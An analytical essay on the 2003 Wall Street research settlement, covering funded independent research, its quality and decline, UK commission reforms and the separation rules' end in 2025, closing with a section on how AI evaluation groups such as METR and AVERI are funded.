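People in the research business said critics were counting the wrong readers. Michael Mayhew, whose firm Integrity Research Associates tracks and rates research providers, conceded to Time in 2009 that individual investors might not have been opening the reports, but said investment professionals were reading them and presenting the contents to clients. Catherine Odelbo, who ran stock research at Morningstar, told Scott that brokers were doing this too.

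Odelbo's company was one of the largest recipients of settlement money, and Mayhew's business depended on a healthy market for independent research, so neither was neutral. Chadwick's figures are better support for their claim because the bank recorded who visited the site. Most of the hits came from brokers, who had no duty to go there. The claim also fits what happened in the late 1990s. If few individuals read research reports, many of those who bought on inflated ratings must have heard about them from brokers or the press. A second opinion that reached brokers would have reached investors in the same way.

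How much this helped customers depended on what the broker did next. A broker who read a gloomy outside report might have stopped recommending the stock, which would have helped customers who never knew the report existed. Another broker might have mentioned outside reports only when they agreed with the bank. Steven Caruso, a lawyer who specialized in securities arbitration, told the Los Angeles Times that conflicting opinions put the broker in a tough spot and seemed to shift the burden from the firm to the broker. If the research reached customers mainly through brokers, the bank's employees were again choosing what customers heard, regardless of which research the consultant had bought.

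Wachovia had openly accepted that role. A team there read the outside research and filtered it for the bank's advisers, because the team's manager thought several conflicting reports would give customers "a lot of paper" and no answers. This filtering was probably more useful to a busy customer than a link to a website, but it depended on trusting the firm that did it, and the settlement existed because regulators did not trust the banks with research.

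Nobody seems to have published a record of which independent opinions brokers passed on to customers. The banks had the data for a better test in their trading records and the ratings they printed on confirmations. If brokers took the independent research seriously, then among stocks the bank rated the same, they should have been less likely to recommend buying those that independent analysts rated poorly than those the analysts liked. A consultant with access to the records could have checked this at each bank without asking customers whether they had read the research.

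## Whether the research was any good

Research on the years just before the scheme began gives some reason to expect that the independent reports were worth reading for brokers and customers.

Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, tracked both groups' ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that market movements and the share's general riskiness do not explain. Stocks that independent firms rated a buy had abnormal returns 0.031 percentage points a day higher than stocks that banks rated a buy, or almost 8 percentage points over a year of roughly 250 trading days. To earn that difference, an investor would have had to trade whenever a firm changed a rating, and trading costs would have taken some of it.

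Independent firms did worse than the banks on hold and sell ratings, by 1.8 basis points a day, or about 4.5 percentage points a year. Perhaps bank analysts, who had reasons to avoid a poor rating, gave one only when the case against a stock was overwhelming.

The independents' advantage on buy ratings grew after the NASDAQ index peaked on March 10, 2000, and it was especially large for companies that had recently sold new shares. Banks had just earned fees from those companies or hoped to earn them again. Barber and colleagues concluded that banks had been reluctant to downgrade stocks whose prospects had worsened, as Merrill Lynch's analysts were with GoTo.com.

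Those were unusual years, though. *Reassessing the Returns to Analysts' Stock Recommendations* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2003) found that in 2000 and 2001 the stocks analysts liked most trailed the market by about 7 percent a year, while the stocks they liked least beat it by more than 13 percent. An independent firm could beat the banks in that market just by downgrading falling favorites sooner. Barber warned that the period was short and that regulation would affect whether the independents' lead lasted (UC Davis, *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*).

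Regulation was already changing when customers started getting independent reports in July 2004. Clarke, Khorana and colleagues (2011), in *Independents' day?*, studied ratings from November 2000 to December 2007. According to GAO, they counted analysts as independent only if their employers had never managed a share offering or advised on a merger in that period. After the new industry rules and the settlement took effect, analysts at firms with banking business issued fewer strong buy ratings than the independents did. Excessive optimism had been the banks' main weakness, and the independent reports probably had less of it to correct. The finding doesn't show that independents had become worse at picking stocks, because a strong buy can be right.

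The independent firms in the 1996 to 2003 data also had to find their own customers, whereas independent firms under the settlement got theirs through a court order.

### Funded and unfunded work from the same firms

*Independent analyst research* (Buslepp, Casey and Huston, 2024) compares the research that settlement money paid for with other research by the same firms. The settlement-funded research appeared to be of lower quality, and it got worse in the later years of the scheme, when the firms could no longer expect further funding. The paper concludes that unbiased research is not necessarily better.

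*Did They Get What They Paid For?*, a 2014 draft by Buslepp, Casey and Huston, was an earlier version of the study. According to *Independent Analysts’ Estimates of Firm Value* (Allee, Erickson and colleagues, 2017), the draft covered 2004 to 2009, the years of the scheme, and found that the funded analysts made worse stock recommendations than both independent firms that got no settlement money and firms that were not independent.

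The comparison within the same set of firms is the most informative of these. Independent research firms differ from investment banks in many ways besides who pays them, such as their analysts' experience and access to company managers, and they can differ as much from each other. Comparing a group of firms with itself removes most of those differences, so the consultants' choice of firms can't easily explain the gap. It could still explain part of the gap if the weaker firms wrote more of the funded reports.

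The result also implies that firms did separate work for the settlement or covered different companies for it. If a firm had sold the same report to a bank and to its own subscribers, the funded and unfunded versions would be equally good. The settlement encouraged both practices. Matching a bank's coverage could push a provider into industries it didn't know well, and Merrill Lynch's consultant wanted simpler reports for the public. Either could have lowered the measured quality of the work even if no one put in less effort.

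The lower-quality reports could still have been useful, since even a mediocre one could have warned a customer off a stock like GoTo.com. But regulators had paid for research from established firms, and on this evidence they did not get those firms' usual standard of work.

### How a known end date can reduce effort

The "horizon effect" is a fall in the quality of work as the end of its funding approaches. A simplified example shows how it can happen even when the fee never changes.

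Suppose a consultant pays a research firm $500,000 a year to cover a list of companies. The contract lasts one year, and the consultant can then renew it for a second and final year. Careful work costs the firm $300,000 a year and hasty work costs $200,000, but the chance of renewal is 90 percent after careful work and 50 percent after hasty work.

The contract can't be renewed after the second year, so careful work that year would cost $100,000 more and earn nothing extra. A firm interested only in profit therefore does hasty work and makes $300,000. In the first year, it has to weigh the saving from hasty work against the risk of not being renewed and losing that $300,000.

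| First-year choice | Profit in year 1 | Chance of renewal | Expected profit in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | $200,000 | 90% | $270,000 | $470,000 |
| Hasty work | $300,000 | 50% | $150,000 | $450,000 |

Careful work comes out $20,000 ahead, so the firm does careful work in the first year and hasty work in the second.

The outcome depends on how closely the consultant checks. If hasty work had a 65 percent chance of renewal, it would bring in $495,000 over the two years, and the firm would do hasty work in both. With the same figures over five years, the firm works carefully for four years under the stricter consultant and for three under the laxer one. If the consultant renews every contract regardless of quality, the firm has no reason to take care in any year, so quality is low from the start and doesn't fall.

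Firms also have reputations to protect. If Morningstar would have lost subscribers elsewhere by writing poor reports for a bank's customers, it had a reason to take care until the settlement ended. The temptation to do careless work was probably strongest at firms that relied most on settlement money.

Consultants could drop a provider for poor work, but every provider knew the settlement's end date, so the incentive to do good work could have weakened as that date approached (a horizon effect).

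In 2003, the law professor John Coffee warned in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* that research firms might try to please the banks to keep their contracts. If that had been the main pressure, it should have eased as the contracts ran out, and the research should have improved. Buslepp and colleagues found that the research got worse, so pleasing the banks was probably not the main pressure, perhaps because the consultants decided what to buy.

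The finance professor Andrew Metrick argued in the same article that people who aren't willing to pay for research won't get good research. Customers never paid for the settlement-funded reports, so his argument predicts low quality throughout. That fits the other half of the evidence but can't explain a decline.

### Other explanations for the decline

The last two years of the scheme overlapped with the financial crisis, when many forecasts went wrong whoever was paying for them. Forecasting was also getting harder over a longer period. *Did analyst forecast accuracy and dispersion improve after 2002* covers earnings forecasts from October 1993 to September 2013. They became more accurate for a short time after the new regulations of the early 2000s, but over the longer period accuracy fell significantly and analysts disagreed more. The article mostly attributes this to the quality of companies'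 financial reports.

A fall in the quality of funded research would therefore be weak evidence by itself. A fall relative to the same firms' unfunded research in the same months would be much stronger evidence, because a crisis that hurt both equally would not widen the gap between them. But the crisis hurt some companies more than others. If the funded reports covered more banks and property companies, their quality would have fallen more in 2008 even if every analyst had worked as hard as before.

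Differences in readership and report format are less of a problem for the horizon explanation. If short, simple reports for the public are less accurate than long ones for professionals, that would have been true in both 2005 and 2009. Such differences could explain why funded research was worse on average, but could explain the decline only if they grew over time.

The same reasoning applies to indifferent buyers. The banks had little reason to complain about poor independent research in any year, and a consultant who never checked the work would have received poor work from the start, as in the example. Weak supervision could cause a decline only if it weakened over time.

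The consultants may have lost interest too, because their own role was ending along with the scheme and they had little to gain from replacing a provider with six months left. This would still be a horizon effect, but it would start with the buyer and need a different remedy. Holding back part of the fee until the provider's forecasts can be checked would help if providers cut corners at the end, but it would do little if the person doing the checking had also lost interest.

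Deutsche Bank's later timetable could help show whether the research declined because the funding was about to end or because of the crisis. Its obligation started about half a year after the first ten banks' and should have ended about half a year after theirs. If the approaching end of the funding caused the decline, research for Deutsche Bank's customers should have declined later than research for the other banks' customers, whereas if the crisis caused it, both should have declined at the same time. The test would have limited power, because a provider that also sold to other banks would probably have given them all the same reports.

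We can be more confident that funded research was worse than about why it declined. The horizon effect is still the simplest explanation, because it predicts both the direction and the timing of the decline from facts every provider knew when it signed. But there was only one scheme, and most of its funding ended on the same date, so the evidence can't rule out the financial crisis as the cause.

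### Bias and accuracy

Less biased research isn't necessarily more accurate, though many people assumed that the independent research regulators bought to reduce bias would be both. Forecasts are biased if they are too high or too low on average, and accurate if their errors are typically small in either direction. Suppose a company always earns $1.00 a share. One analyst forecasts $1.10 every year, and another alternates between $0.70 and $1.30. The second analyst is unbiased, but has errors three times as large.

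Allee and colleagues found that independent analysts were less optimistic than analysts at large investment banks. They studied more than 61,000 price targets, which are analysts' predictions of a share's price, usually a year ahead. The typical independent target was 5.5 percent above the current price, compared with 11 percent for large investment banks. The independents were especially cautious about companies that needed more outside financing, which are the companies a bank would most want as clients. The targets date from 2010 to 2015, after the settlement payments had ended, so the results describe independent research in general and not the settlement-funded kind.

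Shares reached the independents' price targets within a year 74 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the banks' targets. That is not a sign of skill, because the independents' targets were lower and so easier to reach. Allee and colleagues found that the independents' targets were further from the actual price a year later. The independents' earnings forecasts were also slightly less accurate, with a median error of 0.58 percent of the share price, compared with 0.51 percent for bank analysts.

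The independent analysts had less experience and followed fewer companies. Once Allee and colleagues controlled for the analysts' characteristics, the difference in price-target accuracy disappeared, but the difference in optimism remained. The independents seem to have been less optimistic because they had no banking business, and less accurate because of their inexperience and narrow coverage. Five years of guaranteed payments could more easily pay for research from firms without a banking business than for experienced analysts with broad coverage.

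A conflict of interest can also come with useful information. *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues, 2011) examined analysts whose employers had lent money to the companies they covered. These analysts forecast earnings more accurately than others, but only after the loan was made. They were also too optimistic. The loan probably gave them both better information and a reason to favor the companies, and a rule excluding these analysts would have removed the information along with the bias.

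Some measures of quality are harder to interpret. In *Do independent research analysts issue more or less informative recommendation revisions?*, Casey (2013) found that share prices moved less when independent analysts changed their ratings than when bank analysts did. Allowing for the analysts' ability, the complexity of what they covered and their firms' resources reduced the gap but didn't close it. Casey also found that portfolios based on bank analysts' ratings generally beat those based on independents', and that independents' rating changes were still less informative after the settlement.

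However, price reactions partly measure how many people see the research. A bank with thousands of brokers and large institutional clients can move a share price more than a small research firm with the same opinion. Settlement-funded reports would have looked poor by this measure even if they had been excellent, because so few customers opened them.

The studies of the banks' own analysts show a similar split. GAO reviewed ten studies of what happened after the reforms. Five of the six that looked at optimism found that ratings had become less positive. But only one of three studies found that recommendations had become more profitable, and only one of four found that investors reacted more strongly to them. One study found that bank analysts' earnings forecasts had become less accurate relative to other analysts'. Officials at an institutional money manager told GAO that research was "more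 independent but not necessarily better".

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, thought accuracy was the wrong place to look for gains, because conflicts of interest have little effect on it. They measured bias instead, and GAO reports that they found analysts overestimated earnings less after the settlement. But they also note that a 2006 version of Clarke and colleagues' study found no effect on the relative bias of analysts' earnings forecasts.

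A conflict of interest does not guarantee bad research. In *Worth the hype*, Billings, Buslepp and Huston studied cases where companies paid for research on their own stock, usually because no bank analyst covered them. They found no significant bias in earnings forecasts one and two years ahead, and share prices rose after favorable recommendations and fell after unfavorable ones. Buslepp and Huston also worked on the study that found faults in settlement-funded research, which was designed to be free of conflicts.

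The two studies don't show that it is better for companies to pay for their own research. According to Accounting Today's *Research Compares Paid-for Stock Analysts with Auditors*, the sample had 247 reports, which is small enough to miss a modest bias. The companies and the comparison were also different. But the study does count against the idea that the payer's interest alone determines the quality of the work. It compares paid-for analysts with auditors and credit-rating firms, which also take money from the companies they assess.

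### Effects on companies and other analysts

Independent research may have been useful even when customers ignored it and its stock picks were mediocre. Allee and colleagues saw some signs that bank analysts were less optimistic about companies that independent analysts also covered. An earlier study they cite, by Gu and Xue, found that independents forecast earnings less accurately than bank analysts from 1989 to 2002 but kept other analysts more disciplined.

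Huang, Jeanjean and Lui (2023), in *Analyst independence and earnings management*, found that companies managed their earnings less when independent analysts made up a larger share of the analysts following them. Earnings management means using the leeway in accounting rules to make profits look better or steadier than they are. It fell significantly at companies affected by the settlement's support for independent research. When the support ended, the effect disappeared and the analysts' influence returned to about its level before the settlement.

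This is the best evidence that the research money did some good, and the effect didn't depend on anyone visiting a bank's website. Managers may have been more careful with their accounts simply because more analysts whose firms did no banking business were examining them.

The timing leaves room for doubt, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts shortly before the scheme began, and the payments ended in the aftermath of the financial crisis. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by also studying closures and mergers of independent research firms, which reduced coverage for reasons unrelated to the settlement's timetable, and they found effects in the same direction.

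Their result is hard to reconcile with a steep decline in effort. If providers had mostly stopped paying attention by 2008, managers should have noticed before the money ran out. But finding doubtful accounting and predicting share prices are different skills, so a provider could have become worse at recommending stocks while its analysts still read the accounts.

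## What happened when the payments stopped in 2009, and what lasted

The ten original banks' duty to offer independent research ended in late July 2009. According to Time, the purchases that stopped were worth nearly $90 million a year and were spread over an estimated 60 to 70 research firms. The consultants' role ended too, and no rule required the banks to replace the research they had been buying.

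In April, Time suggested that a handful of banks might keep buying because the research helped their clients or was good marketing. No public source seems to name one that did. A bank could have signed a new contract quietly, but one that valued outside research as marketing would have had good reason to announce it. In 2004, American Banker's commentator expected the settlement to make independent research a normal part of the business, even at firms that didn't have to offer it. But five years of required buying don't seem to have persuaded the banks to continue voluntarily.

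### What Morningstar lost

Morningstar is the only supplier whose accounts show how much revenue it lost when the scheme ended. It signed up with five banks in 2004 and was supplying six by the end. According to its *2009 Annual Report*, its revenue from stock research was $9.4 million lower in 2009 than in 2008 because the settlement work had ended.

The banks paid for about seven months of 2009, so the $9.4 million is roughly five months of lost income. At an even rate, the settlement had been worth about $22 million or $23 million a year to Morningstar, a quarter of everything the banks were spending on it. This estimate assumes the company's other sales of stock research held steady. If they fell during the financial crisis, the settlement was worth somewhat less. As a partial check, the settlement and two lost consulting contracts had together brought in about $40 million a year, according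 to Morningstar's *2010 Annual Report*.

Morningstar could absorb the loss of the settlement payments, which made up less than 5 percent of its $502.5 million revenue in 2008. Revenue fell to $479 million in 2009. Excluding acquisitions and currency movements, it fell 9 percent, and the end of the settlement explains only about a fifth of that. Clients were also cutting their budgets, the two consulting clients had left, and internet advertising was weak.

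The effect on profit was larger than the effect on revenue. Morningstar spends heavily on databases and software but little on serving each additional client, so losing a client saves it little. Its operating margin fell from 26 percent in 2009 to 22 percent in 2010. The company attributed the drop partly to the loss of $40 million a year, although it was also restoring bonuses and benefits it had cut during the downturn.

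Morningstar continued its stock research and doubled its number of clients for that research in 2010. After July 2009, customers of the six banks could still get Morningstar's opinion of a share, but their bank no longer gave it to them free, printed next to its own rating.

### Where the smaller firms went

Without Morningstar's share, about $67 million a year remained for the other 60 or so firms, an average of roughly $1 million each. Standard & Poor's and Argus were also large suppliers, so most firms got less. A small firm could still have depended on the money. James Gellert, whose firm Rapid Ratings sold research under the settlement, told Time that many of the smaller firms would merge or "dry up and go away."

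Time reported that one supplier, Thomas White International, which had formed a group with four other firms to win settlement money, was going back to managing money for institutions. Another, Ross Smith Energy Group, a Canadian firm that followed oil and gas companies, was moving into investment banking. That would give its analysts the conflict of interest that had disqualified investment banks from supplying independent research.

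Argus joined two other research firms and the London Stock Exchange in a service that covered smaller companies if they paid for it. Most European independent research firms considered this arrangement incompatible with independence, according to Heaney's *Has independent research come of age?*, a 2011 report commissioned by their trade association. The evidence that it biases research is thin. Billings and colleagues found no significant bias in company-paid forecasts, though their sample was small. But a research firm that needs a company to renew its contract has a reason to review it favorably, and so does an evaluator hired by an AI developer.

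Rapid Ratings sold financial analysis to companies that wanted to know how sound their business partners were. These customers had better incentives than the banks had under the settlement. A manufacturer loses money if a supplier it relies on fails, so it wants to hear bad news early and has no use for a report that flatters the supplier. The drawback is that only paying customers received the analysis.

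Argus's president, John Eade, said demand was shifting from ratings and reports toward meetings with analysts and company executives, and expert networks, which connect investors with people who know an industry. Those services also went to professionals. Michael Mayhew of Integrity Research, who had defended the scheme by pointing to its use among brokers, thought it was "absolutely clear" that individual investors would have less information.

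### The settlement's end and the financial crisis

Independent firms were already losing business before the payments stopped. On July 9, 2009, Langton (2009), in *Third-party U.S. research providers see commissions tumble*, reported a survey of institutional fund managers by the consultancy Greenwich Associates. Independents received 11 percent of the trading commissions that American managers spent on stock research in 2009, down from 18 percent in 2008.

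The end of the settlement can't have caused that fall in commissions, because the banks were still buying research when Greenwich did its survey. The survey also measured different money. Settlement payments came from banks and paid for research for their customers, while the commissions came from fund managers buying research for themselves. Fund managers might have cut back because they expected their suppliers to close, but nothing Greenwich reported suggests this.

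A general fall in spending would not explain it either, because a fall in share means that the independents lost proportionally more than the banks did. Greenwich's Jay Bennett thought that institutions wanted direct access to analysts more than published reports, and that large banks had the resources to provide it. Heaney's interviews in Europe also suggest that when commissions shrink, a bank that holds the money can pay for its own research first, and fund managers have less left to try new providers.

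The independents' share grew for several years after 2003, but their growth with professional customers stalled in 2007 and 2008, while the settlement money was still being paid. Regulators might have hoped that five years of guaranteed purchases would give independent firms time to build a paying clientele, and some firms did build one.

The independent research industry was still shrinking in 2012. Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades* summarizes a Reuters report from that year, which found small research houses struggling to survive and cited Integrity Research's forecast that spending on independent research would be 24 percent lower than in 2008. The article attributed the decline partly to the end of the settlement and partly to cost-cutting by banks and mutual funds.

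The end of the settlement was probably the smaller cause of the 24 percent fall. Heaney cites Integrity's estimate that North American spending on independent and related research was $1.8 billion in 2010. The settlement's $90 million would have been 5 percent of that. If spending in 2008 was at least as high, the end of the settlement would account for no more than about a fifth of the fall. But Integrity's total included expert networks and survey firms, which got little or nothing from the settlement. The loss of settlement money mattered much more to firms that wrote reports on individual stocks, especially for the public, than the industry total suggests.

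Eliot Spitzer told Reuters that the independent firms had the same problem as newspapers, whose readers still wanted the stories but would not pay for them. He was right that few individuals had ever paid for such research, but few of the banks' customers had read it even when it was free.

### How Britain changed what fund managers paid for

Little of the settlement money reached Europe. Britain instead changed how professional investors paid for research, without requiring anyone to buy it.

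When a fund buys or sells shares, it pays a broker a commission out of its investors' money. Brokers used to include research and other services in that price. In 2001, a British government review led by Paul Myners found that this gave fund managers a reason to choose brokers for the extra services when another broker might have traded on better terms. From the start of 2006, Britain's financial regulator allowed managers to spend commissions only on trading and research, and required them to tell clients how much went on each.

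The industry responded with commission-sharing arrangements, which let a manager trade with one firm and get research from another. Suppose a manager's trades produce £100,000 in commissions at one bank, and the two agree that £40,000 covers the trading. The bank holds the other £60,000 until the manager says who should get it. The manager might leave £45,000 with the bank for its own analysts and have the bank send £15,000 to an independent firm.

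Heaney quotes a large fund manager who adopted the system early. Before the change, the firm's ten main brokers handled 70 percent of its trading and research. Afterward they handled 80 percent of its trading but supplied only 60 percent of its research.

Independent research grew in Europe at about the same time as it shrank in the United States. In an annual survey where fund managers vote for the research they value, the number of independent firms among the top 250 rose from 27 in 2008 to 31 in 2009 and 37 in 2010. Their share of the vote rose from 2 percent to 3 percent. One firm, Redburn, which was also a stockbroker, won nearly half of the points that went to the twenty highest-placed independents.

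Heaney's report is favorable to the independents, whose trade association paid for it, and there are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. The survey covered Europe, not just Britain. European independents also started from a low base. Integrity estimated that in 2010 independent and related firms took about 17 percent of research spending in Europe and about 25 percent in North America. Some of the growth came from the crisis, because banks cut research staff in 2008 and 2009 and some of those analysts set up on their own. American fund managers could also pay independents out of commissions, as the Greenwich figures show, so access to commission money can't explain the whole difference.

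Differences within Europe suggest that the payment rules mattered. France, Denmark, Germany and Finland had introduced similar arrangements, while Spain, Italy, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland had not. Independent firms told Heaney that they made little headway in the countries without them. Fund managers there saw research as something banks gave away and had no cash budget for it.

British payments depended on what users thought of the research. Many large fund management firms gave each of their managers votes, worth a set amount of money, to distribute among research providers. A provider that wrote poor reports could expect fewer votes in the next round. These arrangements had no end date, so providers always had another payment to work for. Under the settlement, an outside consultant chose the research for customers who mostly didn't read it, and every provider knew when the money would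 stop.

They had plenty of faults. Some independents waited more than 100 days for their money, and busy fund managers often forgot to vote for small providers. Banks also charged for introductions to company executives out of commission money, which left less for research. One broker told Heaney that fund managers would never press hard for a better system because they were spending their clients' money. The rules also did nothing for individual investors, who had been the reason for the American settlement. Several of the fund managers Heaney interviewed valued independent research because few others had it, so they would not have wanted everyone to get it.

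Heaney advised the independents not to ask for subsidies or a guaranteed share of the market, because either could damage the quality of their research, which was their main selling point. His clients would have collected such a subsidy, so he had no reason to exaggerate its dangers. He gave no data to support this warning, but it fits what Buslepp and colleagues found about research the settlement paid for.

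### What the separation rules changed

The settlement's other remedy, rules that kept investment bankers away from analysts, continued after 2009. Researchers have studied these rules in much more detail than the effects of independent research. Most of the evidence is favorable, though the most often quoted figure is weak evidence that the rules worked.

The ratio of buy to sell ratings at banks and brokerage firms fell from 35 to 1 at one point in 2000 to 3 to 1 in June 2003, according to a 2006 study by Brad Barber and colleagues that GAO reviewed. The drop began in mid-2000, two years before any new rule, and all of it came before the court approved the settlement in October 2003. Share prices were collapsing, and analysts would have downgraded many companies anyway.

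The share of companies with sell ratings may have changed little after the separation rules took effect. The research tracker Investars told Time that 15 to 20 percent of the companies that banks covered had a sell rating in 2009, up from 1 or 2 percent around 2000. But at the pre-rule ratio of three buys to one sell, a bank that rated 45 percent of companies a buy would already have rated 15 percent a sell.

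The threat of regulation may still have contributed. Buy ratings fell faster at the settling banks than at other firms after NASD adopted its industry-wide rule on analysts' conflicts in 2002. Those banks were under investigation at the time, so the difference could be due to fear of Spitzer as much as to the new rule.

Better tests compare how analysts treated their own firm's banking clients with how they treated other companies. Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009), in another of the studies GAO reviewed, looked at analysts whose firms had recently sold a company's shares to investors. Until August 2002, these analysts were more likely than others to rate the company a buy. From September 2002 to December 2004, that difference largely disappeared, but they were still less likely than others to rate the company a hold or a sell. Customers who already owned the shares and were deciding when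 to sell would therefore have gained the least from the change.

Two other studies came closer to testing whether analysts meant what they published. An analyst's earnings forecasts imply what a share is worth, and a sincere analyst should recommend shares that look cheap on those forecasts. GAO reports that before October 2000, when the SEC stopped companies from giving selected analysts information in private, analysts on average gave better recommendations to shares that looked worse on their own forecasts. The mismatch shrank after that change, and the relationship turned positive after the industry rules and the settlement. The second study found that recommendations followed forecasts more closely after NASD's 2002 rule. Both studies had to assume how analysts turn a forecast into a value, but they measured the same mismatch that Merrill Lynch's e-mails had exposed in individual cases.

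None of this separates the effects of the settlement from those of the industry-wide rules, which appeared at nearly the same time. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* describes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that separates them. All large banks had to follow the industry rules, but only twelve had signed the settlement, so the researchers could compare those twelve with the other large banks between 1998 and 2009.

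They compared each recommendation with the median for all analysts covering that company, then checked whether analysts were more generous to their employer's banking clients, the companies for which it sold shares or bonds or advised on a merger. Before the settlement, analysts at both the twelve settling banks and the other large banks favored clients. Afterward, the bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the settling banks, while analysts at the other large banks still strongly favored clients, giving them more good ratings and fewer bad ones.

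The bias that remained at the settling banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, and the bias had gone by the end of the period. At the other banks, new analysts were as biased as old ones. Larocque attributes the difference to changes in the twelve banks' culture, hiring or training, and to the investigation and penalties, which had made biased research more expensive for them. She concludes that the industry rules were largely ineffective at the other large banks.

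This is the strongest evidence that the settlement improved bank research, but it can't show which part was responsible, because the penalties, separation rules, outside monitors and independent research all applied to the same twelve banks. So few customers read the independent research that it probably did little to restrain the banks' analysts, although Allee and colleagues saw some signs of an effect. The study ends in 2009, so it can't show whether the bias returned once the payments stopped.

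Compliance records suggest that the banks took the separation rules seriously. The outside monitors concluded that all twelve had put effective procedures in place. GAO reported that the industry's own regulators examined compliance with the settlement 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found problems in eight of those examinations. Three of the eight involved the separation rules. In one, a bank's systems had failed for nearly nine months to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers.

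Banks also had to report their own failures. Most of those they reported to the SEC involved independent research, such as not telling customers it was available or leaving ratings off account statements. Banks had to get these notices right on every statement and trade confirmation, so they had many more chances to make a mistake. Still, a bank that cared whether its customers saw the research would probably have noticed the mistakes sooner.

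The separation rules left in place the conflict Senator Shelby had predicted, because analysts' pay could still depend on the firm's overall profits. State regulators, investors and academics raised this with GAO. A consumer group said the only complete solution was to forbid firms from doing both kinds of business.

### How the separation rules ended, 2010 to 2025

The purchase requirement was due to end in 2009 unless somebody extended it, and nobody did. The separation rules, by contrast, would continue until new regulation replaced them or the banks persuaded a judge to change them. After five years the banks could ask for changes, and the SEC was expected to agree unless it thought a change would harm the public interest. These different defaults help explain why the purchase requirement lasted five years and parts of the separation rules lasted more than twenty.

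On August 3, 2009, about a week after the requirement to provide independent research ended for most of the banks, they told the court in a letter that they "strongly believe[d]" every remaining provision of the settlement should be removed. According to the SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010), the agency wanted to keep many of the provisions, and the banks accepted a shorter list of changes.

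Judge Pauley approved most of that list on March 15, 2010. He removed the settlement's bans on bankers influencing analysts' pay and on analysts helping to win banking business, because industry rules already contained similar bans. The banks still had to keep analysts and bankers physically apart, and bankers had no say in the research budget or in which companies analysts covered. Someone from the bank's legal or compliance staff still had to be present when a banker asked an analyst about a possible deal.

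The judge refused one request that the SEC had not opposed. The banks wanted to let their bankers ask analysts about general market and industry trends without a chaperone, as long as each bank trained its staff and added controls.

The remaining rules applied only to the banks that had settled. GAO counted about 220 firms that did both banking and research in late 2010, and noted that customers of firms outside the settlement were getting less protection. In January 2012, it recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to turn the remaining rules into regulations for all firms, and the SEC agreed to do the assessment. In 2015, FINRA introduced Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts across the industry. It requires barriers between analysts and bankers but gives firms more freedom to choose them, including where to use chaperones.

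The banks used that rule to argue for ending the settlement in motions filed in June and December 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), they argued that the settlement often required a chaperone for harmless conversations that Rule 2241 would allow without one. On December 5, the SEC (2025) consented to ending the remaining requirements, saying that the change was in the public interest and depended on the court's approval.

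Commissioner Mark Uyeda welcomed the decision in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (Uyeda, 2025), calling the requirements outdated and costly. He said it was no coincidence that Wall Street had published much less research since 2004, especially on smaller companies, but gave no evidence that the settlement caused the decline. The settlement bound only twelve firms, several of which no longer existed by then, and banks had other reasons to cut research, including the same cost pressure that hurt the independent firms.

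Arthur Levitt, who had chaired the SEC in the 1990s, attacked the decision in the Wall Street Journal on December 21. Lofchie's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* reports that two SEC directors replied that the settlement had always been provisional. Lofchie, a lawyer who supports the change, adds that the settlement should have expired after five years by its own terms. That is true of the research purchases, but the settlement set no end date for the separation rules and only allowed the parties to revisit them after five years.

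FINRA's chief executive, Cook, also replied to Levitt, in *Time to Move On*. He said that the court had approved the change and that FINRA's rules covered more than 250 firms that the settlement did not cover. He also used one of Levitt's examples against him. In 2014, an analyst at a firm outside the settlement had improperly helped it compete to sell a company's shares to the public. Cook pointed out that analysts at several of the settling banks had done the same in that deal, and that FINRA had punished all of them under its own rules.

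Cook's example shows that the settlement did not stop every breach, and that regulators could punish breaches without it. It doesn't show how many conversations the chaperones prevented, because those left no record. The study that Larocque describes is better evidence for Levitt's view, since bias fell sharply only at the banks that had signed the settlement. It shows that the older industry rules did not work well on their own, but its data end six years before Rule 2241 began, so it can't show whether the newer rule does.

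## Who pays for AI evaluation now, and the 2025 proposal for a pooled fund

AI evaluators rely mainly on donations in late 2026. AI companies pay for some evaluations directly and support many more by giving evaluators free use of their models and computers. No court order gives evaluators a steady buyer, whereas the settlement gave research firms one for five years.

### Donations and free computing

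METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Nearly all of its funding comes from donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a significant amount of free model use from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

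Without that free use, METR would have to spend donors' money on the products it tests. It would also lose access to unreleased models, which it couldn't buy because only their developers can grant it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a looser rule on donations than METR. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded it to promote audits of AI developers and work on standards for them. It doesn't conduct audits itself. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of leading AI companies, though no executives. Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know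 where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right about their motives, but AI company employees often own shares in their employers, and under METR's stricter rule nobody has to judge donors' motives.

Some donors can give much more. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that also supports AVERI, gave $22.7 million to the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch AI measures what models can do and tracks the industry, but does not audit safety practices. The grant was nearly twice what AVERI was seeking for two years. But a field that relies on a few large donors has to study what those donors care about, and none of them is obliged to renew a grant.

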